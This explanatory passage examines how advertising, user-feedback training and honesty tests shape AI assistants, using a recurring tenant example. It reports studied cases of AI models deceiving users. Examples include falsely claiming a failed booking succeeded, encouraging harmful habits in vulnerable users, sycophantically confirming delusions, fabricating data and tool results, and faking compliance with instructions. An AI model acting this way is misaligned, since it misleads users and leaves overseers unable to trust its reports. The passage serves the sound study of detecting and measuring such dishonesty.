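Advertising in chat products is no longer hypothetical. Salvi and colleagues report that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, and they describe the norms for disclosing it as still emerging. Two years earlier, Werner and colleagues noted that Microsoft had started marking the advertisements in its chatbot, but that companies hadn't agreed on what to mark or how. (Legal duties to disclose are a separate matter.)

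The experiments give little reason to think that labels alone will help much. In the book experiment, the warning and the labels together lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Detection improved, but the average score was still only 35.1%, even though the labels were in plain view. The researchers suggest that participants may not have connected the labels with bias in the chatbot. Some may also have thought that an openly labelled promotion didn't count as bias, in which case the score understates how well they understood the labels.

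*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in a smaller experiment, in which 179 people used a chatbot that worked personalised product mentions into its ordinary answers. Even with an advertising notice on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements, and very few clicked on the notice. Some noticed the products but didn't think of them as advertising. People found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible and helpful than answers with none. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive.

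So a company may lose some trust if it labels its advertising, but get better ratings if it hides the advertising than if it has none. So many people may have missed the advertising partly because the notice sat in a corner of the screen, while several participants looked for information by asking the chatbot about its advertisements. A statement inside the answer, next to the recommendation, might work better. *LLMAdBench* (2026) points out that earlier studies hadn't established how an advertisement's position in an answer affects people's reactions, or how disclosure changes this effect.

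Sponsorship labels are less effective in a conversation than on a search page, even if everyone reads them. On a search page, the label separates the paid result from the rest, so the user can skip that result. In a conversation, the same model describes the sponsored insurance policy and its rivals, and it may also choose which rivals to mention. A tenant who sees a "Sponsored" tag beside one insurer can't tell from the tag that the assistant left out a cheaper one.

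She can't find this out by asking again in a new conversation, because the sponsor's instruction would apply there too. An assistant from a company without the same sponsor might mention the missing insurer. She could also decide what she needs before asking, such as cover for water damage up to a certain amount, and compare the recommended policy with a list from a broker or a regulator. That takes longer than accepting the recommendation, and she has no reason to do it unless she already suspects a sponsor.

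## How user ratings shape the system being rated

The tenant clicked the thumbs-up button under her lease summary, telling the company that the summary was good, and found out four years later that it wasn't. If the company trains its next model on clicks like hers, that model will write more summaries of the same kind. Ratings can also improve an assistant, because users notice many real faults, but users can't mark an answer down for a fault they miss.

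### What users send back

People react to answers in several ways, often without thinking of it as feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a review of a faulty update, lists three signals the company checks when it tries out a new model on a small group of users: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. A company may also learn from edits, complaints and cancelled subscriptions. The table shows why each signal is hard to interpret.

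| Signal | What the tenant might do | What the company can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Approves the lease summary | Whether she compared it with the lease |
| Choice between two answers | Picks the longer of two summaries | Whether both leave out clause 31 |
| Edit | Changes a date in a letter to her landlord | Whether the date was wrong or her plans changed |
| Complaint | Reports a wrong figure for the deposit | How many others saw the same error and said nothing |
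| Leaving | Cancels her subscription | Whether the cause was a bad answer, the price or a rival product |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are attractive as training data because they cost the company nothing. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that each rating applies to a single answer, while standard RLHF needs people to compare two answers to the same prompt. Other training methods can use single answers marked good or bad.

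### From choices to a score

Developers call the model that learns to predict people's choices a reward model. It gives each answer a score, *r*, and usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which the Search Arena researchers used to compare whole AI models. Here the formula gives the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*B − *r*A))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

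When they then train the assistant's model towards higher scores, they usually add a penalty that keeps it from straying too far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty and the training works perfectly, the result is

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((*r*A − *r*B) / β).

When β is small, a narrow lead in the scores becomes a large difference in how the assistant behaves.

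### How many users have to check

Suppose the assistant can answer the tenant's question about ending the lease early in two ways. One answer is confident and wrong. The other is right but hedged, because the clause is badly written. Users who check the lease always approve of the right answer and reject the wrong one. Among the rest, 80% approve of the confident wrong answer and 65% approve of the hedged right one. If *c* is the share of users who check, the approval rates are

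wrong answer: 0.80 × (1 − *c*)

right answer: *c* + 0.65 × (1 − *c*).

If *c* is the share of users who check, the wrong answer wins when 0.15 × (1 − *c*) is greater than *c*, or when *c* is less than 0.15 / 1.15, about 13%.

The next table shows how this affects training when β is 0.1 and the model starts out giving each answer half the time. It assumes that a user's opinion of one answer doesn't affect her opinion of the other, and that users who like both or neither choose between them at random.

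| Users who check | Approve of the wrong answer | Approve of the right answer | Choose the wrong answer over the right one | How often the trained model gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 65% | 57.5% | 95% |
| 5% | 76% | 67% | 55% | 86% |
| 13% | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 64% | 72% | 46% | 17% |

When 5% of users check, only a small majority choose the wrong answer, but the trained model gives it 86% of the time. Training moves the model towards whichever answer scores higher rather than preserving the split in opinion. A small change in how many users check can therefore change which answer the model usually gives.

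The approval rates in this example are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If the gap between the two answers were 30 points instead of 15, 23% of users would have to check, rather than 13%. With the original gap, 26% would have to check if checkers found the error only half the time. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the Claude conversations that Anthropic classified, but that figure leaves out anything they looked up outside the chat. Users also have to check before they rate. The tenant discovered clause 31 four years later, and she is unlikely to go back and change her rating.

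A company that knows the right answer can make up for a lack of users who check. Giving 13% of the weight in training to a grader that has the correct answer, and the rest to users who don't check, would also produce a tie in approval. OpenAI says it considers correctness, among other things, when choosing its training signals. Such graders are easiest to build for mathematics and code, harder for leases, and impossible for judging whether the tenant should have opened a shop.

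### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in real people. They trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it, during which they could write tests and run the program. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

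For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of answers to the same kind of question, and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This was a reasonable stand-in because evaluators in a trial had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

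| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although the work was hardly ever more correct. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't being lazy.

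These results now look weaker than they did in 2024. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the questions never received the passage, so their scores could reflect how good an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The software also shortened the passage given to the model being trained, and in about 87% of cases the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

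They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original result depended partly on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

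Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. That is a fair point about the reward model, because many raters won't read a forty-page lease either, but it is less convincing about the model being trained, which could hardly learn to answer correctly without seeing the evidence. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, the programming task or the other version of the questions, so their work doesn't overturn the whole study. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to what RLHF does when a company gives its models the documents they need.

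### Misleading only the users who reward it

A model usually has little information about paid evaluators, but users tell it about themselves, so it can learn to treat users differently based on what they say. Williams and colleagues studied this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned it. Over several rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried to book, or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea.

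In another setting, which resembled therapy, most simulated users approved of sensible advice, but some approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour earns the highest average rating because it gains approval from the vulnerable users without losing any from the others. The descriptions often hinted that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the result held without that hint.

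Most users would find such a fault very hard to discover. A careful person who tested the assistant would get careful answers, and so would anyone who asked her for a recommendation. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original.

The researchers' attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped claiming success but became better at talking users out of their trips, which is less blatant and probably harder to notice. Adding examples of safe behaviour improved the therapy model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

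The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out a small group if that group's ratings differ from everyone else's. It can't show how many real people would reward the same things as the simulated users, because the researchers decided what those users would reward. They acknowledge that one setting, in which users who tried something harmful always had a good experience, was unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from this training, but even these are small by current standards.

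### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI saw how user ratings could affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's review, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This fits the 13% example, in which giving more weight to approval from people who haven't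 checked the answers can be enough to make the worse one win.

Before the release, several of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who had tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model based on those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

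After monitoring the release for two days, including user feedback, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. The review doesn't explain why user feedback helped reveal a fault it had helped cause. Perhaps the average rating stayed high while a minority of users complained in detail, or perhaps people changed their minds after several conversations.

The review gives no figures for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and can't separate their effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a release even when users in a trial like the model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to invite volunteers to try some models early.

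An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people regret an answer after a week, but it wouldn't have helped the tenant, who was satisfied for four years.

### Conversations that people rate highly and may regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, provides broader evidence on what users approve of. The study looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users, meaning that they might come away with false beliefs or that they handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the AI. In some, Claude told users who believed that others were spying on them that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seem to have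 sent word for word.

Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs. Milder risks were more common, particularly in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across subjects, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more kindly than coding sessions doesn't fully explain it.

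Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude, but well below average when users had acted on its advice against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me". But the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, so low ratings were almost inevitable. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because those people apparently hadn't noticed anything wrong.

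The comparison involves different conversations, so it can't show how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Most users never click a thumb, and those who do may be unusual. The mix of people who rate can also change. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in the rated data during 2025, and they suggest this may be partly because better models gave people fewer simple failures to complain about. If so, the thumbs a company relies on may increasingly reflect whether the model pleased people, and less whether it worked.

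The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models would favour disempowering answers. They took 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate up to 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Having more answers to pick from didn't much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may explain why it didn't favour disempowering ones as users seemed to. But it didn't discourage them either, so a developer would need something else to reduce them.

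### Public leaderboards

Companies also compete for public ratings on sites such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Wen and colleagues note that companies use such rankings to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although many votes come from untrained, anonymous people who may spend only a minute on the task.

These rankings often use Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. If 5% of voters checked the answers in the lease example, a model that always gave the confident wrong answer would win 55% of the votes against one that always gave the hedged right answer, and would rank 32 points higher. People who used the ranking to choose between the two would pick the model that gives wrong answers.

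Some distortions, such as voters' preference for longer answers, are easier to correct than the effect of errors that voters miss. A site can estimate how much length contributes to winning and subtract it from each model's score, but it can't do the same for missed errors unless somebody finds them first.

Luck can also distort a ranking. With about 1,200 votes against an equally good rival, chance typically moves a model's score by around 10 points. If a developer tested ten equally good versions and published only the best result, that score would be about 15 points too high on average. Readers can't judge a small lead without knowing how many versions the developer tested.

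Leaderboard votes still have one advantage over thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which is that a visitor who sees two answers side by side can notice when they disagree. Votes can also be useful for training. When Chandna and colleagues used Chatbot Arena votes with a model and a reward model that were both given the full passage, the answers became much more accurate. So the votes contain information about quality, but a high rank alone is weak evidence of how often a model misleads people who don't check.

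### Faults that show in a user's mood

Users' reactions can also help a developer decide which conversations to inspect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. They then consider whether the assistant might have caused the change, quote the evidence, and group similar cases. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models to improve the mood score, which a model could raise by flattering users.

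Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to include a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one case, a user felt an earthquake and asked where it had been centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, and when the user objected, it repeated its answer and said there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet. The program deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. A reviewer who saw only the program might have approved it, because the mistake became clear only when the user came back and complained.

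The judges sometimes found faults that users didn't seem to have recognised, even though the users' mood had suffered. More capable judges also did better on test conversations that human experts had labelled. That is encouraging, though OpenAI's staff built the test and used OpenAI's models as the judges.

The method is biased towards faults that upset people. Suppose the mood worsens in one conversation in ten, and these conversations are twice as likely as the others to contain a fault. Only 2 / (2 + 9), or 18%, of the conversations with faults would then be among them. Nobody would inspect the tenant's happy conversation about her lease, or many of the conversations in which Claude's users cheerfully adopted a false belief. OpenAI also searches only the conversations of users whose settings allow it to use their data, and people who opt out may use ChatGPT for more sensitive things.

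### Incidents that people post online

Outsiders can read only those of a company's conversations that users publish. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to scheme, for example by deceiving its user or ignoring instructions.

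Common Dreams (2026), a news site, describes several of the incidents. One user said that a coding agent called CofounderGPT had repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and then made up data to support the claim. Another user had suggested changes to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. For months, xAI's assistant Grok gave her ticket numbers and review times for a human review process that didn't exist. The researchers considered most incidents low-stakes.

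A collection like this covers products from many companies and can reveal faults that no developer has disclosed. But it contains only what people noticed and chose to post publicly on one platform. Dramatic failures are likely to be overrepresented, and quiet omissions like the missing roof clause will hardly appear. The 698 incidents are about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this isn't the rate at which AI systems scheme, because people tend to share conversations in which something remarkable happened.

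The posts also vary in strength as evidence. A log containing a made-up dataset is fairly strong evidence of what happened, while an assistant's confession is weaker. CofounderGPT said it had been rushing "so you'd stop being angry", and Grok admitted to a long deception. But both statements are generated text and may just match what an angry user seemed to expect, so neither is good evidence of why the system behaved as it did.

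The number of incidents per month rose almost fivefold during the study. Common Dreams reported this as chatbots scheming "nearly five times as often", but that doesn't follow, because people may have used agents more, given them longer tasks, or become more interested in catching them scheming. Later counts have the same problem. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, the Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. News of the attack on Hugging Face that month may have prompted more people to post.

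To turn these counts into a rate, researchers would need to know how many tasks users gave AI systems each month and what share of the failures users noticed. Developers know the first number for their own products, but nobody knows the second. A post can still be useful without either number if it includes the user's request and the log, because a developer can then run the same task a thousand times and count how often the model makes the same false claim.

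## Tests that separate honesty from accuracy

A developer can run one task a thousand times and count its model's false statements, but that count measures accuracy. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions about leases and get 80 right. The first has misread 20 clauses and makes the same mistakes however the questions are asked. The second gets 95 right when the questions are neutral, but gets 15 of those wrong when the user seems to hope for a different answer. Only the second is dishonest, yet both score 80%.

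Accuracy scores also rise when a model learns more, even if it has not become more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often mistake accuracy for honesty. They cite Anthropic's 2023 model card, which defined its honesty tests as checks on whether models give accurate information. System cards still contain accuracy results that readers could mistake for evidence of honesty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users of earlier models had flagged a factual mistake, but the test does not distinguish plain mistakes from dishonest answers.

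To measure honesty, a tester also needs evidence of what the model holds true.

### Asking with and without pressure

Suppose a letting agency's private instructions to its assistant mention that a shop's roof leaked last winter, but tell the assistant to present the building as sound. A tenant asks about the roof, and the assistant says the roof has never leaked. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists this kind of pressure as one of six in MASK. The other five push the model to deny a well-known fact, stand by a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, finish a misleading draft, or produce disinformation.

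In the agency's case, the instructions supply the fact. For facts that a model has to know from training, such as the American poverty rate in 2020, Ren and colleagues ask about the fact three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no fact, they add two indirect questions. When the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model then reads every answer and extracts the value it commits to, and a program compares the values. An answer under pressure that differs from the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that differs from the truth counts as an inaccuracy. The honesty score is

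1 − (number of lies / number of examples).

Under this formula, neither evasive answers nor answers from a model with no consistent belief count as lies. Of the ten models in the main results table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, so its honesty score was 73.4%. But none of the models was openly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of Claude's score came from examples in which it evaded the question or had no consistent belief. An assistant that replied "You'd have to ask the landlord" about the roof would get a perfect score. The lease summary without clause 31 would too, because MASK doesn't count omissions.

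Models ranked very differently on accuracy and honesty. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because only a model with a consistent belief can lie by this definition, and larger models answered the neutral questions consistently more often. Still, the results don't support the hope that models become honest simply by knowing more.

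Those models date from early 2025 or before. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) gives a much higher figure for a newer model, apparently its MASK score. If so, Opus 4.7 lied in only about 8% of examples. That is probably a real improvement, but the test is too imprecise to rank models that score this well. Ren and colleagues' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time, so grading errors could easily be larger than the gap between two good models. Developers could also have trained on the 1,000 public examples, though the researchers keep another 500 private to check for this.

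A MASK score also combines lies to the user with lies on the user's behalf. A model that writes a false press statement at its user's request may harm the public, but it hasn't misled the user. The tenant would care more about the results for instructions like the agency's than about the overall score.

### Making wrong answers costly

A model can mislead people without contradicting any of its beliefs, by presenting a guess as knowledge. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This inconsistency is good evidence that the model didn't believe any of the dates.

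"Why Language Models Hallucinate" partly blames hallucination on the way developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may rate that response below a passable answer containing an error. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns none, so even a wild guess is better.

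They propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and taking off points for mistakes. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The average score for answering becomes 4*p* − 3.

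| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, accuracy only | Average score for answering, threshold 0.75 | Best choice with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | Abstain |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | Abstain |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two assistants each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, one admits that it doesn't know, while the other guesses and gets six right. The guesser wins on accuracy, 76 to 70. With a penalty of three points for each wrong answer, the guesser scores 76 − 3 × 24 = 4, while the other assistant still scores 70.

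Real models differ in the same way. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 86% of the time instead of abstaining, compared with 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. So GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all the questions, and with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer it would score about −54 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.7 would get the same score if it answered only 26% correctly. Applying a penalty afterwards is a little unfair, since a model told about the penalty might have abstained more, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question.

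Even with a stated threshold, the score doesn't separate honesty from accuracy. A model that is 95% sure of a wrong answer loses as many points as one that bluffs. A tester can learn more by repeating the questions at several thresholds. As the threshold rises, a model that acts on its own uncertainty will answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right, while a bluffing model will answer about as many at 0.9 as at 0.5.

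No single threshold suits every use. The tenant might accept a 50% chance of error in a guess at the shop's age but want 90% confidence about a tax deduction, for which the formula would set a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues admit that any fixed set of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, but they want thresholds added to the main benchmarks, including those for coding. Developers care most about those scores, and one extra honesty test would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 still guessed far more than its rivals in the Artificial Analysis test.

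### Missing files and broken tools

Suppose the tenant asks an assistant to summarise the attached lease but forgets to attach it. The honest reply is that no lease is attached. If the assistant produces a summary anyway, it has made a false claim about its own work. Testers can set up many such cases, and they know the honest answer in advance, without working out what the model believes about leases.

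Anthropic tests honesty with prompts that refer to missing attachments, contain unfilled blanks, or need a tool the model doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, says earlier models often failed by inventing a command and its result, as if a database had run it. Mythos Preview more often said that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

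The table compares these results with accuracy on factual questions. The false-premise test checks whether the model corrects a user whose question assumes something untrue.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, SimpleQA Verified | about 46% | 70.2% |
| Right answers, 100Q-Hard | about 41% | 60.1% |
| Honest about a false premise | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Invented nothing when a tool was missing | 26.0% | 84.8% |

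Accuracy rose by 19 to 24 points, while honesty about false premises rose by only 4 and honesty about missing tools rose by 59, so these tests evidently measure different things. Opus 4.6 was the best earlier model on both sets of factual questions, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.5 when a tool was missing (26.0% compared with 35.1%). Someone who picked Opus 4.6 for its accuracy would have got a model more likely than Opus 4.5 to invent a search result. Anthropic has released several models since, and these figures shouldn't be applied to them.

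OpenAI runs similar tests. In one, the task requires a web search but the search tool doesn't work, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks, Sol misrepresented its work, for example by claiming checks it hadn't made, four times as often as Astra. These ratios are useful for comparing the two models but not for predicting how often users will encounter dishonesty, because "ten times as often" could mean 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to bring out dishonesty and ran both tests without the instructions its products use to discourage dishonesty.

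A test with a planted fault covers only the kind of failure its designer thought to plant. A developer can train a model to mention missing attachments, but the model may still claim to have reviewed every file when it skipped some, as agents did in the tests by Smyth and colleagues.

### Training a model to confess

AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked. Ordinary training gives them little reason to admit it, because doing so may lower the reward for the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that disincentive.

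OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report, called a confession, after answering. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore earns reward for admitting it without losing any reward for the answer.

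In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef trying a new sport, in sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make it look as if it had complied, but one sentence marked "(12)" has 20 words. A user who didn't count the words could easily have missed the failure, but the model acknowledged it in its confession.

Across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. The model therefore hid about 9% of its violations if it broke an instruction in half of its answers, but 44% if it did so in only a tenth of them. Users can't judge from the average alone how far to trust a confession that reports no violations.

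The main argument for the method is that telling the truth is easier than inventing a story good enough to fool the judge. OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all violations. This is encouraging because developers rarely have a perfect judge. But the argument holds only if lying in the confession stays harder than telling the truth, which may not be true for a much more capable model.

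Confessions are also poor at revealing mistakes that the model hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all the missed violations came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions. If the assistant overlooked clause 31, its confession would probably omit it too, but if the assistant left the clause out to keep the tenant happy, a confession might reveal that.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that confession training could make a model's ordinary answers worse, because it changes the same weights that produce them. The paper instead proposes training a small add-on to report honestly and keeping it switched off while the model writes its main answer. OpenAI calls its own work on confessions a proof of concept and used relatively little training data.

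Even without such training, some models admit to lying once the pressure to lie is gone. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of the role that had encouraged it to lie and asked whether its earlier answer was true, its replies matched MASK's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

### Reading a model's activations

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also inspect its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in these numbers. If *h* stands for the activations, a simple probe estimates the chance of deception as

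1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Here *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and *b* is a learned constant.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained such probes mainly on Gemma 2 9B, a small model that anyone can download. They gave the model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell the two cases apart. To keep the probe from simply recognising false sentences, they left out the last five tokens of each statement. With "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", for example, the remaining words didn't show whether the sentence would call the blue whale the largest mammal or the smallest.

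They then tested the probes on ten other sets of honest and deceptive answers, using AUC to measure how well each probe separated the two. The last column shows the best of the probes trained for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment.

| Kind of deception | Standard probe, AUC | Best matched probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Denying known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
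| Standing by an earlier falsehood (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Doing badly on a test on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Writing disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Lying in a game, as instructed | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The standard probe was almost perfect at detecting lies that the model was explicitly instructed to tell. But it did worse than guessing on lies about known facts told under pressure, which are closer to what users worry about, usually scoring the honest answers as more deceptive. The best single probe for general use raised the average only to 0.721.

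The figures in the last column are optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results. A developer would have to know in advance which kind of deception to look for. Tests on artificial data suggest that matching the probe to the kind of deception can work when the kind is known, but an unexpected kind would still be a problem. When the researchers trained and tested a probe on the same set, its AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the activations contain the information, but the pattern that reveals one kind of deception often fails to reveal another.

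Even a fairly good probe would raise many false alarms in ordinary use, because most answers are honest. Suppose a probe catches 70% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 30% of honest ones, and one answer in 100 is dishonest. Only about 2% of the flagged answers would be dishonest. Natarajan and colleagues also cite evidence that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, so a probe might flag a harmless bedtime story.

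The tenant can't use this method with ChatGPT or Claude, because the companies don't give users access to the activations. Developers have access and may come to need it. OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations because Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

A developer that tests its own model chooses the questions and decides which results to publish. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's results, and OpenAI published a parallel report.

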